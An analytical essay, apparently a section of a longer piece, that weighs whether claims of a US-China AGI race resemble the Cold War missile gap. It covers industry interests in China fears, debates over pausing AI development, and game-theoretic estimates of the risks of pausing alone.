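The argument over whether Washington is repeating the missile gap began in earnest on 19 November 2024. That day, MeriTalk reported, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations, the first of which was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Commission member Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission also judged the two countries "neck and neck", but the passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* is about critical technologies in general, not only AI.

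Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. None offered evidence that China was racing to build it too. The article cited the missile gap as an earlier case in which claims without evidence were used to justify a large build-up, though its author did not claim to know that China had no such programme.

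Chinese public documents mostly support the critics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The March 2026 five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's chips into one programme, which a large state project would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

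Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, worries that Americans have an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's aims. If he is right, American officials are mirror-imaging by assuming that Beijing wants what Silicon Valley wants. But officials can also underestimate a rival's aims, as American estimators did in the 1960s when they expected Moscow to settle for a modest missile force. Published plans reveal little about secret programmes, and a government that sees AGI as a distant goal today could change its mind after one impressive American system.

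The missile gap is also an imperfect parallel because it concerned how many missiles the Soviet Union had, which satellites could count. Most measurements already put Chinese AI models several months behind, so the AI dispute is mainly about what China intends, which photographs cannot settle. A rival can fake progress, too. The engineer Missy Cummings, whose work the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes, warns that a convincing pretence could lead other countries to spend heavily on copying abilities that nobody has. Faking strength can also backfire on the rival. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would accept that they were behind. Instead, the Americans built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

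Companies have gained from the fear of China, much as the Air Force gained from high estimates of Soviet bombers. Transformer gives several examples:

- In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
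- In 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.
- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, one of the three authors of the malfunction proposal, took a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI war". Scale AI had won a military contract worth $249 million in 2022.
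- In its advice on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its requests for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules.

As with the Air Force, it is hard to tell whether people's estimates reflect their beliefs or their interests. Anthropic cites the Chinese threat as a reason to stop selling advanced chips to China, while some of Trump's advisers cite it as a reason to keep selling them, so that Chinese companies depend on American technology. Since the same estimate is used to support opposite policies, it probably doesn't determine either. Transformer also has an interest, which it discloses, because its main funder paid for research centres that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls.

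### Fear of China in the debate on slowing down

In 2026 the argument moved from whether to spend more to whether to slow down. That spring Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded lobbying group, said such calls played into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

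American talk of a race has also weakened the position of people in China who want restraint. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks, an American researcher, that Trump's new AI plan made it very hard to argue for safeguards in China. The plan's first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. If Chinese officials take that line literally, their worst-case plan has to assume that the United States will develop AI as fast as it can.

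People who favour slowing AI development share some of the fear of falling behind. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to pace its progress, but not to slow by more than the democracies' lead over China. Under that rule, the estimated lead limits how long the slowdown can last. If analysts put the lead at four months when it was really nine, safety researchers would lose five months they could have used, while the opposite error would let China move ahead.

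Transformer reported in May that the U.S. and Chinese governments were considering official discussions on AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they agreed to a dialogue in September. Such talks could correct some overestimates on both sides, though each government will expect the other to hide its best systems.

### If the low estimate is wrong

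Opponents of a pause argue that it would reward any country that ignored it. After the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

The formulas that Roussel and colleagues use show how much the objection depends on the estimate. A state with a lead of 0.3 wins about 95 per cent of the time if both sides race or both pause, and 82 per cent of the time if it pauses while its rival races. But if its analysts have underestimated the rival and the two are really level, pausing alone cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent. The rival has reason to race, because a laggard that does not greatly fear a catastrophe prefers to race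 when the leader has stopped. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

A state that is unsure of its lead should therefore avoid a long pause that it cannot reverse. It could instead lengthen its safety tests by less than the rival's shortest plausible lag, keep chips and staff ready to resume, and delay further only if there is evidence that the rival is also holding back.

A country should protect the AI it has already built. The theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in the war games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, and one theft could wipe out a lead of any length. Better security takes some time and money, but it does not require developers to skip a test, and it protects a paused model as well as one in use.
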